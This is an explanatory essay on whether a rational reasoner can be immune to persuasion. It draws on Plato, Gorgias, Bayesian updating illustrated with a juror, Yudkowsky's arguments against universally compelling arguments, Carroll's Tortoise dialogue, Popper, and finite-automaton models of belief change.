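# Whether a Rational Agent Can Be Immune to Persuasion

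## What immunity to persuasion means

A reasoner is immune to persuasion if nobody can change its beliefs by giving it something to consider, whether an argument, a piece of evidence or a new way of framing a question. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask whether any reasoner could be immune and whether it would still be rational. Both answers depend on what "immune" means. The word could describe a listener who never changes her mind, or one who changes it often but never in a direction that a speaker can choose in advance.

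Greek writers of the fifth and fourth centuries BC already disagreed about immunity to persuasion. Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930) opens with Socrates and Glaucon setting off home from a festival at the port of Athens. Polemarchus and his friends catch up with them and insist, half in jest, that the pair must either overpower the group or stay. Socrates suggests that he could instead persuade them to let him go. Polemarchus asks whether he could persuade people who refuse to listen, and Glaucon concedes that he could not. This kind of immunity requires only a refusal to listen, not skill in reasoning, though people sometimes have good reasons to refuse. A moment later Adeimantus mentions a torch race on horseback that evening. Socrates, who is willing to listen, takes an interest, and he and Glaucon stay.

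Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric from Sicily, thought listeners far more vulnerable. According to Barnes, in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*, he discussed speech at greater length than any other surviving author before Plato. His *Encomium of Helen* defends Helen of Troy by considering the possible causes of her departure (the gods, force, speech, love) and arguing that none of them makes her guilty. He argues that if a speech persuaded her, it compelled her, because speech acts on the soul as drugs act on the body. Drugs can cure or kill, and speeches can bring grief, pleasure or courage, or poison the soul. He thinks people are easily persuaded because nobody remembers the whole past, observes the whole present or foresees the future, so most people on most subjects rely on opinion, which is unsteady. *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza* (Łapiński, 2025) connects the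 power Gorgias gives to speech with his treatment of soul and body as a unity. It is uncertain how seriously Gorgias meant his argument, since he ends by calling the speech his plaything.

In *Timaeus*, Plato takes a position between these. He holds that instruction produces understanding, while persuasion produces true opinion and can overcome only true opinion. Someone who understands still listens to opposing arguments, but she keeps her belief because she knows the reason for it.

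### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion means changing what a reasoner believes by giving it something to consider. The persuader is the party that chooses what to present, and the listener is the reasoner whose beliefs may change. A blow to the head or a drug can also change beliefs, but neither gives the listener anything to think about. Conditioning by reward is closer to persuasion. A child who gets a sweet for each repetition of a slogan may come to believe it, and the child is aware of the sweets, but they have no bearing on whether the slogan is true. Coercion mainly affects conduct. A threat can give a witness a strong reason to say that the defendant was at home without giving the witness any reason to believe it. Immunity to persuasion would not protect a listener against any of these methods.

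Other definitions are narrower. Robin McKenna's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025) uses Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional attempt to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person has some measure of freedom. Gorgias would have rejected the last condition, because his defence of Helen depends on persuasion having left her no freedom.

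Manipulation is harder to classify. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, locates it in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, tricking the target into a faulty state of mind, or applying pressure short of coercion. Each family misses familiar cases. Guilt trips do not bypass deliberation altogether, nagging involves no trick, and pure misdirection involves no pressure. The pressure account matters least for questions about belief, because a parent who is nagged into buying a phone does not think any better of it.

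On a definition that McKenna takes from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, a persuader rationally persuades a listener if the persuader gives her only reasons, she changes her mind because she recognises those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. McKenna also distinguishes the rationality of the persuader's method from the rationality of the listener's response, which matters for immunity. A film about factory farming may state no argument, but a viewer who changes her mind because of what it shows can still be responding to good reasons. Conversely, a historian can present only facts, and dryly, but choose them to lead the reader to the conclusion the historian wanted.

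That last case is hard because the listener gets real evidence and the persuader tells no lies. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses "paltering" for the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression, as distinct from stating falsehoods or passively leaving things out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a more sympathetic persuader, who sincerely believes her thesis and argues for it with good reasons, but withholds a true fact because she fears it would mislead the listener into rejecting the thesis. Breakey calls this rational manipulation only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Jurors often do have such a reason, because courts tell them that the rules exclude certain kinds of evidence, such as a defendant's past misconduct. They therefore know that the lawyers may be leaving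 things out. This knowledge makes a large difference, as a simple calculation shows.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A reasoner's prior is its credence before it considers new evidence. Suppose a juror begins a trial with a prior of 0.2 that the defendant is guilty. Her odds are her credence in guilt divided by her credence in innocence, 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4.

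The prosecutor now shows her that a fibre from the scene matches the defendant's coat. The juror thinks a match has probability 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.3 if he is innocent, the coat being a common one. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 correspond to a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43. Changing credences in this way is called conditioning. If the fibre had not matched, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and her credence would have dropped to 1/29, or about 0.03.

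Now suppose that the prosecutor's laboratory tested ten fibres, and that she shows the jury one match without mentioning the other nine. If the tests are independent, a guilty man's coat would almost certainly match at least one of the ten fibres, and an innocent man's coat would do so with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. A juror who knows that the prosecutor shows only matches has learned only that there was at least one. The likelihood ratio for that is about 1.03, so the juror's credence should rise from 0.2 to roughly 0.205. A juror who took the same exhibit at face value would raise her credence much more, even though every statement about it is true.

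Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled listeners who don't consider that the evidence they receive may have been selected to persuade them. Their starting point was the American tobacco industry, whose research committee in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed the findings favourable to smoking. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment, watch some of the scientists and update their beliefs on the results. A propagandist also forwards them every real result that happens to favour the old treatment, without interfering with the research. Under many settings, the scientists all became more than 99% confident that the new treatment was better, while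 the policy makers became nearly certain that the old one was. The policy makers' beliefs were more accurate when they listened to more of the scientists directly.

The abstract describes these policy makers as rationally updating on all the evidence available to them, but this is disputable. They apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result, but they ignore the propagandist's role in selecting results and sometimes count a result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If they know who is sending them results, they are failing to use that evidence. The description is fair if they have no way of knowing, and the model then shows how people can reason correctly by their own standards and still reach badly mistaken conclusions.

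### Four senses of immunity

A listener has total immunity on a question if no input through its ordinary channels changes its belief about that question. For example, a juror might decide that the defendant is guilty when he walks in, then follow every word of the trial without changing her mind. Neither the prosecutor nor the defence can persuade her, even if the defendant is innocent.

Immunity on average is much weaker than total immunity. It means that, by the listener's own probabilities, no persuader can shift its expected credence in a chosen direction. The juror who conditions on the fibre test is immune in this sense. Before she hears the result, she gives a match a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. She therefore expects her credence to become 3/7 with probability 0.42 and 1/29 with probability 0.58, which averages to 0.2, her starting credence. Her credence can still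 change a lot when she hears the result, so she is far from totally immune. Her immunity on average also holds only by her own probabilities. If she believes that the prosecutor reports every test, but the prosecutor reports only matches, an onlooker who knows this can predict that her credence will rise.

A listener has bounded immunity if no selection of true statements can push its credence beyond a fixed limit while the matter is undecided. Suppose a juror raises her credence a little with every prosecution exhibit, whatever the exhibit shows, but has resolved never to go above 0.9 until the defence has finished. The prosecutor can take her to 0.9 by bringing enough exhibits, and she could have predicted this. She has bounded immunity but lacks immunity on average. The juror who conditions is immune on average but has no such bound, because a long enough run of matches would carry her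 past any limit short of 1.

A listener is immune to falsehood if persuaders can get her to accept true claims but, except with tiny probability, not false ones. For example, a juror might accept a fibre match only after her own laboratory has repeated the test, with a one-in-a-million chance of passing a false match. The prosecutor can still mislead her about guilt, which the laboratory doesn't test, by choosing which real matches to present. An innocent man's coat would match about ten fibres out of thirty-three. If the prosecutor presents only those ten, a juror who ignores how they were selected multiplies her odds of guilt by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which raises her credence in his guilt from 0.2 to above 0.9999.

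The juror who made up her mind at the door trivially has both immunity on average and bounded immunity, since a credence that never moves cannot drift or overshoot. But she lacks immunity to falsehood, because nobody can persuade her of the true claim that the man is innocent.

### What "rational" requires

The word "rational" is about as ambiguous as "immune". On one reading, being rational requires only consistency or, more broadly, states of mind that fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who inconsistently believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. The requirement also applies to credences. The evidence might permit a credence of 0.61 in a claim, and it might permit 0.4 in its negation, but nobody can reasonably hold both at once, because they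 do not add up to 1. One can check for this kind of fault without knowing anything about the person's situation or evidence, so a juror whose beliefs all fit together counts as rational in this sense even if she has ignored the entire trial.

A stricter reading adds a rule for change over time: when evidence arrives, a rational reasoner conditions on it. By this rule, a juror is irrational if she hears about a matching fibre, agrees that guilt makes a match three times as likely, and keeps her probability of guilt at 0.2. The rule constrains her starting probability much less, so two jurors with very different priors can both follow it perfectly and still disagree. A rule may also be impossible to carry out. A quantity is computable if some program always halts with its value. The juror's sums are easily computable, but some precisely defined quantities are not, and no machine can exactly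 follow a rule that requires one of those.

On the third reading, being rational means responding to reasons, which for beliefs are mainly evidence. Believing in astrology is then irrational, no matter how well it fits with the believer's other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the orthodox view in epistemology. Some writers, mostly on practical reasoning, use "rational" to mean only "coherent". Others think coherence and responding to reasons are the same thing since, on their view, a person's evidence is part of her mind and ignoring it is a kind of incoherence. The usual reply is the example of a baseball fan who honestly overestimates how strongly the evidence favours her team. She is more confident than her evidence warrants, but her attitudes don't conflict with one another. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) defend the distinction and argue that coherence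 is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

If being rational means responding to reasons, total immunity to persuasion is irrational by definition, at least on any question where contrary evidence could turn up. A belief that no input can change does not respond to evidence. But this settles the matter only for people who already define rationality that way. It leaves open whether a totally immune reasoner must contradict itself or break Bayes' rule, and requiring consistency alone seems to do little to rule out a mind that rejects every argument.

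Responsiveness to reasons does not guarantee true beliefs either. Defenders of this reading usually say that a person is responsible for responding only to the reasons she has. Someone who eats fish without any sign that it carries salmonella makes no mistake in reasoning, although the salmonella was a decisive reason not to eat it. Similarly, the juror cannot respond to the nine fibre tests that the prosecutor kept from her, but if she knows how prosecutors choose their exhibits, she can take that into account.

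## No argument convinces every possible mind

If there were an argument that every mind had to accept, no reasoner could be totally immune to persuasion on the question it settled. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, denies that any such argument exists. He was mainly attacking the idea that a sufficiently advanced machine would have to arrive at the correct morality, but his reasoning applies to the claim that the sky is blue as much as to the claim that murder is wrong.

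### The symmetry argument

The argument starts from the premise that minds are physical systems that obey laws. When a juror accepts the prosecutor's case, her brain changes because of the state it was in and the sights and sounds that reached it. The second premise is that for any lawful system that responds to an input in one way, somebody could specify another lawful system that responds to the same input differently. So for any argument that convinces one mind, there is another possible mind that hears the same argument and is not convinced.

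Yudkowsky illustrates this with a mind containing a transistor, an electronic switch, whose output of +3 volts at a certain moment indicates that the mind has just accepted a persuasive argument. A second mind is nearly identical but has a trapdoor under the transistor. At that moment a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the mind does not accept the argument. The second mind breaks no law of physics, because its builders put the grey man there. Anyone who thinks the argument convinces every mind has to suppose that something would stop him. Yudkowsky pictures a little blue woman, whom nobody built, climbing out of nowhere to strangle the grey man because the argument is so compelling.

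A commenter on the essay asked how the two figures differ, since a mind might contain an ordinary cause that overpowers the grey man. A mind with such a cause would accept the argument. But a universally compelling argument would need the blue woman to appear in every system, including those whose builders left her out.

Yudkowsky thinks the belief in arguments that would convince every possible mind rests on the picture of a ghost in the machine, a core of pure reasonableness that looks over the mind's own machinery and overrules it when it conflicts with a good argument. Minds can review and correct their own reasoning, but more machinery does the reviewing, and the result depends on how that machinery works.

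Computer programs make the second premise more exact. Suppose a program answers "accept" or "reject" to any text a user types. A programmer can add an instruction that compares each text with one stored argument and reverses the answer if the two match. The new program answers every other text as the old one did. The change adds only the stored argument and a few lines of code, so anyone who can write the first program can write the second.

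Neither premise guarantees that the altered system is still a mind that disagrees. Another reader imagined a computer copy of himself attached to a small device. Whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue, the device resets the copy to the state it was once in after someone asked whether the sky was green. This reader would call the copy a mind and the device external to it. The same objection could be made to the grey man, who looks like a saboteur falsifying the verdict of a mind that has already accepted the argument.

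Yudkowsky has a second example that avoids the complaint. Two reasoners each watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. The first uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, so she expects the next ball to be red with probability (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. The second expects red with probability only 2/7. Both follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors about the barrel.

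Yudkowsky does not say what the second prior is, but one that works is easy to find. Suppose the barrel holds twelve balls and nobody puts back the ones they draw. The first reasoner initially thought every number of red balls from 0 to 12 was equally likely, which leads to Laplace's rule. The second was certain that the barrel held six red balls and six white. After the five draws, she knows that two red balls and five white ones remain, so her probability for red is 2/7. Both gave red a probability of 1/2 before the first draw, so the same five balls raised the first reasoner's probability and lowered the second's, although nothing interfered with either one's reasoning. A third reasoner, who was certain that somebody had chosen each ball's colour by tossing a fair coin, would say 1/2 both before and after the draws.

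The third reasoner is not totally immune, since a look inside the barrel would change her mind about the next ball. But no sequence of draws can change her mind while balls remain, even though she obeys Bayes' rule throughout. Yudkowsky allows that the second reasoner's prior may be less reasonable than the first's. That depends on what the second reasoner knew, because her prior was better if the barrel was labeled "six red, six white".

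### Counting minds

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), which Yudkowsky published the day before, contains a different argument for a similar conclusion. He considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits (0s or 1s) or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such specifications, a number with about 301 billion digits. Any claim about what all minds do therefore has that many chances to be false. This includes the claim that all minds accept a particular argument, so it seems that there must be an exception somewhere.

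The number of possible minds does not by itself show that every argument would fail to convince at least one of them. As a reader commented under the later essay, the same reasoning would count against the claim that all the numbers from one to a trillion are positive, which has a trillion chances to be false and is true. The size of a domain matters only if its members could be exceptions. A claim that follows from what it is to be a mind is true of all minds, however many there are. If each mind independently had even a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting an argument, at least one would almost certainly reject it, but minds do not accept or reject arguments independently at random.

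Most strings of a trillion bits presumably specify nothing that anyone would call a mind, so there are fewer possible minds than specifications. One commenter thought that no program built from Boolean symbolic logic is a mind, although leading researchers once considered such programs the most promising place to look for artificial minds. Readers of the earlier essay asked what Yudkowsky meant by "mind", and he gave no definition that would let anyone count minds.

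The large numbers support Yudkowsky's practical advice to resist generalising about all minds. He warns that people who try to imagine a mind in general usually imagine themselves in its place. Someone who accepts a generalisation about minds only because it holds for her friends should expect it to fail somewhere. But this is only a starting presumption, and a specific reason can defeat it. For example, the fact that nearly all prime numbers are odd is no reason to doubt that 2 is an even prime.

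The symmetry argument describes how to construct an exception, so it can show that one exists, which counting cannot. The constructed mind also fits within the limit of a trillion bits. A book of a million characters takes about eight million bits to store in a simple encoding, so a programmer could give a mind of 900 billion bits an instruction to reject the whole book and have plenty of room left.

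### One mind for each argument, or one mind for all

No argument convinces every possible mind, but it does not follow that some mind is immune to every argument. Suppose there were only two possible jurors and two arguments for the defendant's guilt, one from a fibre match and one from an eyewitness. The first juror trusts laboratories but not memory, so only the fibre match convinces her. The second trusts memory but not laboratories, so only the eyewitness convinces him. Each argument fails to convince one juror, but neither juror is immune, because a prosecutor who knows which evidence each juror trusts can convince either of them.

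Now add a third juror, whom neither argument convinces. She rejects every argument, so it is no longer true that every mind has some argument that moves it. But it is still true, as it was with two jurors, that every argument is rejected by some mind. This claim therefore does not settle whether every mind has an argument that moves it. The claim follows if one mind rejects every argument, but it does not imply that such a mind exists, because a different mind could reject each argument.

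Total immunity requires someone like the third juror. Applying the symmetry argument to one argument at a time does not produce such a juror, but a builder can use the same method to create one by changing the system's response to every input. The crudest result is a machine that gives the same answer whatever anyone says to it, and few people would call that a mind. A more interesting system learns, remembers and reasons normally, except that a grey man restores its belief in the defendant's guilt whenever something is about to change it. This system is totally immune to persuasion on that question but can be persuaded on others.

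Such a system is physically possible, but its beliefs may soon become inconsistent. Suppose it learns that the defendant was abroad on the night of the crime and that the murderer was in the victim's house. To remain consistent, it must give up one of these beliefs or decide that the defendant can be in two places at once. The grey man would have to interfere with more and more of the system's reasoning as the evidence grew.

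Conversely, if one mind resists an input, somebody could specify a similar mind that accepts it, this time by building in the blue woman. So for every argument, however bad, some possible mind finds it convincing. Yudkowsky concludes that the power to compel belongs to the minds that process arguments, not to the arguments themselves. An argument's failure to convince must also depend on the mind that processes it.

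A mind may be immune to persuasion even if a similar mind would yield, because the two are different systems. Turning the resistant mind into the other might require changing its parts, which is not persuasion. Whether ordinary inputs could produce the same change depends on which states they can lead the mind to from its starting state, and that varies between systems.

### Compelling to whom?

Some critics think this is trivial, because a designer can build any relation between inputs and outputs, including a system that hears an argument and rejects it. This is correct, at least for anyone who accepts that minds are physical systems, and the argument is short for that reason. But people do not always reason as though they accepted the point. Yudkowsky cites the novelist John C. Wright, who devoted tens of pages of a science-fiction trilogy to a universal morality that was supposed to persuade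 any artificial intelligence. One commenter observed that even people who would never claim to have such an argument often present their arguments as though nobody could reject them.

A more serious complaint, which a commenter made soon after the essay appeared, is that Yudkowsky attacked a position hardly anyone holds. Everyone knows that irrational people exist. Defenders of compelling arguments, according to the commenter, meant that some arguments would convince any sufficiently rational mind. Another commenter named Immanuel Kant as a philosopher who thought that everyone with sufficiently developed powers of reasoning would agree on a supreme moral principle. The mind with the grey man is no counterexample to such a view, because nobody would call it fully rational.

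The strength of this defence depends on what "rational" means. If a mind counts as rational only when it accepts the argument, the argument trivially convinces every rational mind, but so would any other argument given the same definition. Yudkowsky had already complained about people who say that anything that doesn't reason their way is by definition not a mind. If "rational" instead means having consistent credences and conditioning on evidence, the defence fails, because the reasoners at the barrel do both and still disagree about the next ball. A defender could also require reasonable priors, but would then have to say which priors are reasonable without just choosing those that lead to the desired conclusion.

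A better proposal defines a sufficiently rational mind as one that tends to form true beliefs in a wide range of circumstances. This is not circular, because we can check how often a reasoner is right without first deciding which arguments it ought to accept. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay added that the world restricts which minds can last, especially if they must look after themselves or compete with others. A mind that was regularly wrong about food and predators would not survive for long. A more recent commenter argued that a system capable of general tasks needs an accurate model of its surroundings, so it will tend to believe that the sky is blue wherever there is plenty of evidence for it. The claim that all sufficiently rational minds would accept a given scientific theory is therefore not true merely by definition, and it may hold for many theories. Under certain conditions, reasoners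 who start with different priors can also come to agree as they share more evidence.

If rationality means overall success, a mind can be highly rational and still be totally immune to persuasion on a question that seldom matters to it. An excellent engineer might reason well about bridges, money and the weather, yet no evidence could ever persuade her that her great-grandfather was a thief. Her error would do her almost no harm and hardly lower the proportion of her beliefs that are true, so she would pass any test of overall performance that didn't demand perfection. But if rationality means responding correctly to all one's reasons, she is irrational on that question, however well she does elsewhere.

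Another way to defend compelling arguments is to say that everyone ought to accept them, even if some minds never do. A Kantian might hold that every rational being is committed to a moral principle, including those who never admit it. Listing minds that reject the principle could not refute this claim, because it is about what minds ought to accept. But the claim also doesn't show that any argument would persuade every mind, since a juror who ought to be convinced can still vote to acquit.

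The symmetry argument applies to mathematics and science in the same way as it applies to morality. A designer can build a mind that rejects the proof that there are infinitely many primes, or one that looks at a clear sky and denies that it is blue, as easily as one that rejects a moral argument. Some people conclude that morality is arbitrary because no moral argument would convince every possible mind, but by that reasoning arithmetic would be arbitrary too. Most people who are tempted to call morality arbitrary do not think arithmetic is, so they need some other reason for treating morality differently.

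A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people judge every argument about values by the values they already hold, so there is no neutral position from which an argument could show that one set of values is better than another. Whether or not it is true, this claim is about the subject matter of moral arguments and doesn't depend on the possibility of a mind that rejects them.

### Carroll's Tortoise

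The reasoners at the barrel disagreed because they started from different assumptions. It would be more surprising if someone could understand and accept all the premises of a valid deduction and still not accept the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, the mathematician and logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, described such a character in his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), the dialogue received no reply in Carroll's lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew immediate responses from serious logicians. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic.

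The scene in Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* takes place after the famous race, with Achilles sitting on the Tortoise's back. The Tortoise asks him to write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

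Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. They also agree that two kinds of reader might not yet have to accept Z. One accepts that Z follows from A and B but doubts A or B. The other accepts A and B but doubts that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second kind of reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles does what most people would do. He asks the Tortoise to accept the missing link as well:

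- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees to accept C, provided that Achilles writes it in his notebook. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z, because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. But that is another conditional statement, which the Tortoise could doubt while accepting A, B and C. Achilles adds it to the notebook as D, and the Tortoise accepts that too. When Achilles insists that the Tortoise is now logically bound to accept Z, the Tortoise asks him to write that down as E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. The narrator returns some months later to find the notebook nearly full. The Tortoise reckons that they have written down a thousand and one steps, with several million still to come.

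Polemarchus, in Plato's *Republic*, protected himself by refusing to listen. The Tortoise listens to Achilles and grants every premise he offers, but still never concludes Z. He lacks a rule of inference, modus ponens: from X and "if X then Y", infer Y. Adding premises cannot help, because using the rule means actually going on to believe Y. Writing the rule in the notebook only gives the Tortoise another sentence to believe, and he would need to use the rule to infer anything from it.

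Achilles went wrong when he agreed that the step from A and B to Z needed C as a further premise. A reader who can infer needs only A and B. The British philosopher Peter Winch, quoted on Fandom's page *What the tortoise said to achilles*, took this to show that learning to infer is learning to do something, which no set of explicit rules can completely capture. The same page mentions a 1999 survey by Isashiki Takahiro, who concluded that all earlier attempts at a solution had failed and then began his own.

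*Created Already In Motion* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, connects the dialogue to the question of which minds an argument can persuade. The Tortoise's mind needs a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever it already contains X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such process, and adding premises won't give it one. In the essay on compelling arguments, he uses the same comparison against philosophers who want to justify their reasoning to someone who assumes nothing. If they took away every assumption and habit of inference, he says, they would be left with a rock rather than an ideally open-minded student.

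Putting the argument in terms of credences does not avoid the problem. If someone's credences obey the laws of probability and she gives A and B 0.95 each, she must give Z at least 0.9, because Z can be false only if A or B is false, and each has a 0.05 probability of being false. So the Tortoise cannot coherently be certain of A and B but doubtful about Z. But if Achilles points this out, the Tortoise can accept it as another premise in the notebook and still doubt Z. Similarly, a juror might agree with every line of the fibre calculation and with Bayes' rule, yet leave her credence where it was. To apply the rule, she has to change her credence, and she can agree to another statement about the rule without doing that.

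### Argument and the willingness to reason

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, made a related point about people in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, quotes his remark that people must adopt a rationalist attitude before any argument or experience can be effective with them, so argument and experience cannot be the basis of that attitude. Popper was criticizing the principle that one should accept only what argument or experience justifies. The principle does not meet its own standard, because any justification for it would work only on someone who already took justifications seriously.

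Unlike the Tortoise, Popper's person may infer perfectly well, for example when planning a journey, but not care whether her political opinions survive criticism. Argument doesn't change those opinions because she hasn't agreed to let it. Popper called the decision to let argument change one's mind an "irrational faith in reason", which seems to put the rationalist in the same position as any other believer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly asked how a person who relies on evidence is any better off than one who believes on faith, if no argument can persuade someone who starts from nothing.

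Miller, who defends Popper, thinks "irrational" was an unfortunate word. He argues that people may adopt a belief or policy without first justifying it, and that they act against reason only if they keep it after it has failed to withstand serious criticism. Someone who adopts the rational attitude on these terms can abandon it if she discovers something wrong with it, so her attitude differs from a faith that is immune to criticism. This argument would not persuade anyone who has no interest in criticism, and Miller accepts that no argument has force against a person who has renounced reason.

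Miller also denies that logic ever requires anyone to accept a conclusion. In his view, it only prohibits accepting the premises without accepting what follows from them, and there is more than one way to avoid doing that. Suppose a juror is sure that the defendant is innocent, and the prosecutor tells her that only the murderer's coat could match the fibre and that the defendant's coat matches it. She can accept that he is guilty, or she can decide that other people own such coats. Both responses obey logic. A listener can therefore resist a valid argument by giving up a premise, without making the Tortoise's mistake, although her evidence may make that unreasonable.

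Miller inserts "rationally" before "effective" when he quotes Popper. The addition matters because arguments and experiences can also change people's minds in ways that have little to do with reasoning. A man who has stopped caring about evidence may still believe whatever he hears most often, or whatever a confident speaker tells him. Giving up reason would stop good reasoning from persuading him, but it would not protect him from the kind of speech that Gorgias compared to a drug.

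## Beliefs as physical states, and which of them inputs can reach

A short argument seems to show that no reasoner can be totally immune to persuasion. Every belief is a physical state, such as a pattern of connections in a brain or of electric charges in a chip. Physical causes can change any physical state. So no belief is immune to persuasion.

Even if both premises are true, they imply only that for each belief, something could change it. A persuader can work only through the listener's senses, and a surgeon might change a belief that no speech could.

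The same gap exists in a pocket calculator, which displays 56 when someone multiplies 7 by 8. A technician could alter the chip so that it displayed 54, but no sequence of key presses could do that. Key presses can change the number stored in the calculator's memory but not its wiring, even though both are equally physical.

Someone could repair the argument by adding the premise that some pattern of light and sound could do whatever a surgeon can do to a belief. The corresponding premise is false of some physical systems, such as the calculator. The premise is more plausible for people, whose brains change physically whenever they learn something. But it is a claim about how human brains work, and it doesn't follow from beliefs being physical.

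A system's reachable set from a given starting state contains every state that some sequence of inputs can bring it to. A listener is totally immune to persuasion on a question if she has the same belief about it in every state she can reach. The mind whose grey man always restores its belief in the defendant's guilt is totally immune on that question.

### A listener with three states

Suppose a juror is always in one of three states about the defendant's guilt: reject, doubt or accept. An argument for guilt moves her one step towards accept, and a rebuttal moves her one step towards reject. An argument for guilt has no effect if she is already at accept, and a rebuttal has none if she is already at reject.

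| State before | After an argument | After a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| reject | doubt | reject |
| doubt | accept | reject |
| accept | accept | doubt |

She is not immune in any of these states, because some sequence of inputs leads from each state to every other. Two arguments in a row bring her to accept from any starting state. If she starts in reject, the first argument moves her to doubt and the second moves her to accept. If she starts in doubt, the first argument is enough and the second changes nothing. The prosecutor therefore doesn't need to know what she thinks, and he could use the same speech to convince twelve jurors who start in different states.

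A deterministic finite automaton is a system with finitely many states and a fixed response to each input. It is synchronizing if it has a synchronizing word, or reset word, which is a sequence of inputs that brings every starting state to the same final state. The defence lawyer may need less than a synchronizing word. If he only wants to make sure that the juror is not at accept, one rebuttal is enough from any starting state. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) uses the term "avoiding word" for a sequence that rules out a particular state.

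Checking an automaton's states in pairs is enough to tell whether it is synchronizing. If every pair has some input sequence that brings the two states together, a persuader can merge one pair, then merge two of the states that remain, and continue until only one is left. The number of remaining states never rises, because two listeners in the same state respond identically to everything they hear afterwards.

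The complete sequence may be long. According to the Černý conjecture, every synchronizing automaton with n states has a reset word of at most (n − 1)² inputs, which is 81 for ten states. Some automata need that many. Szykuła reports that the conjecture is still open. A classic proof guarantees a reset word of at most (n³ − n)/6 − 1 inputs, or 164 for ten states, and the tighter bounds proved since then also grow with the cube of n.

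We can add a fourth state, entrenched, in which the juror rejects the defendant's guilt and neither input has any effect, so she is totally immune. No sequence of arguments and rebuttals now works from every starting state, because an entrenched juror stays entrenched and neither input can move other jurors into that state. If one of the twelve jurors is entrenched, the prosecutor's speech fails on her but still works on the other eleven.

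This result requires that no input can move a juror into the entrenched state. Suppose a third input, an insult, makes any juror entrenched. The automaton is synchronizing again, because one insult puts every juror in the same state, but entrenched is now the only state they can all reach together. So the existence of a synchronizing word doesn't show that nobody is immune.

A listener who is totally immune to persuasion may still respond to what she hears. An entrenched juror could have two moods: arguments make her angry and rebuttals calm her down. Her state would change repeatedly during the trial, but she would reject the defendant's guilt in both moods.

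States that no input changes would be rare if responses were random. If an automaton has a thousand states and two inputs, and each input's effect on each state is chosen at random, any particular state has a one-in-a-million chance of staying the same under both inputs. The chance that at least one of the thousand does is therefore at most one in a thousand. Szykuła reports that large random automata with two inputs are very likely to be synchronizing. He also cites a proof by Chapuy and Perarnau that the length of the shortest reset word for such automata usually grows no faster than √n log n, where n is the number of states. This is much slower than Černý's (n − 1)². But a mind's responses are not random, and evolution, upbringing or a designer could produce a state that no input changes.

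### Reversibility and convergence

When the three-state juror hears an argument, she ends at accept whether she started at doubt or at accept, so her new state no longer shows where she started. Some systems never lose such differences. For example, a contrarian juror might have only two states, accept and reject, and switch between them after every speech. Two contrarians who start out disagreeing will still disagree after every speech they hear together.

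Each speech permutes a contrarian's states, rearranging them without sending any two to the same state. If every input permutes the states, so does every sequence of inputs, and no sequence can bring two different starting states together. In a finite automaton, any input that does not permute the states sends at least two of them to the same state in one step.

A single speech changes a contrarian's mind, so contrarians are not immune to persuasion. A persuader who knows a contrarian's current opinion can bring her to either view by choosing when to stop talking. But he cannot get a divided audience of contrarians to agree by giving them all the same speeches. If every input permuted a listener's states, no one could talk her into becoming entrenched, because a permutation sends exactly one state to each state, and the entrenched state is sent to itself.

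The laws of classical mechanics are reversible in a similar sense. The complete state of an isolated system at one time determines its state at every earlier and later time, so two copies of the system that start in different states can never be in the same state at the same time. The laws for isolated quantum systems also preserve such differences. If people are made of matter that obeys these laws, it may seem that two jurors who start out disagreeing can never agree.

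But a belief is only part of a juror's physical state. Countless arrangements of a brain's molecules are compatible with believing that the defendant is guilty, and two jurors who share that belief can have different memories of how they reached it. Jurors also constantly exchange heat, air and light with the room. When their opinions converge, information about how those opinions used to differ passes into the rest of their bodies or into their surroundings.

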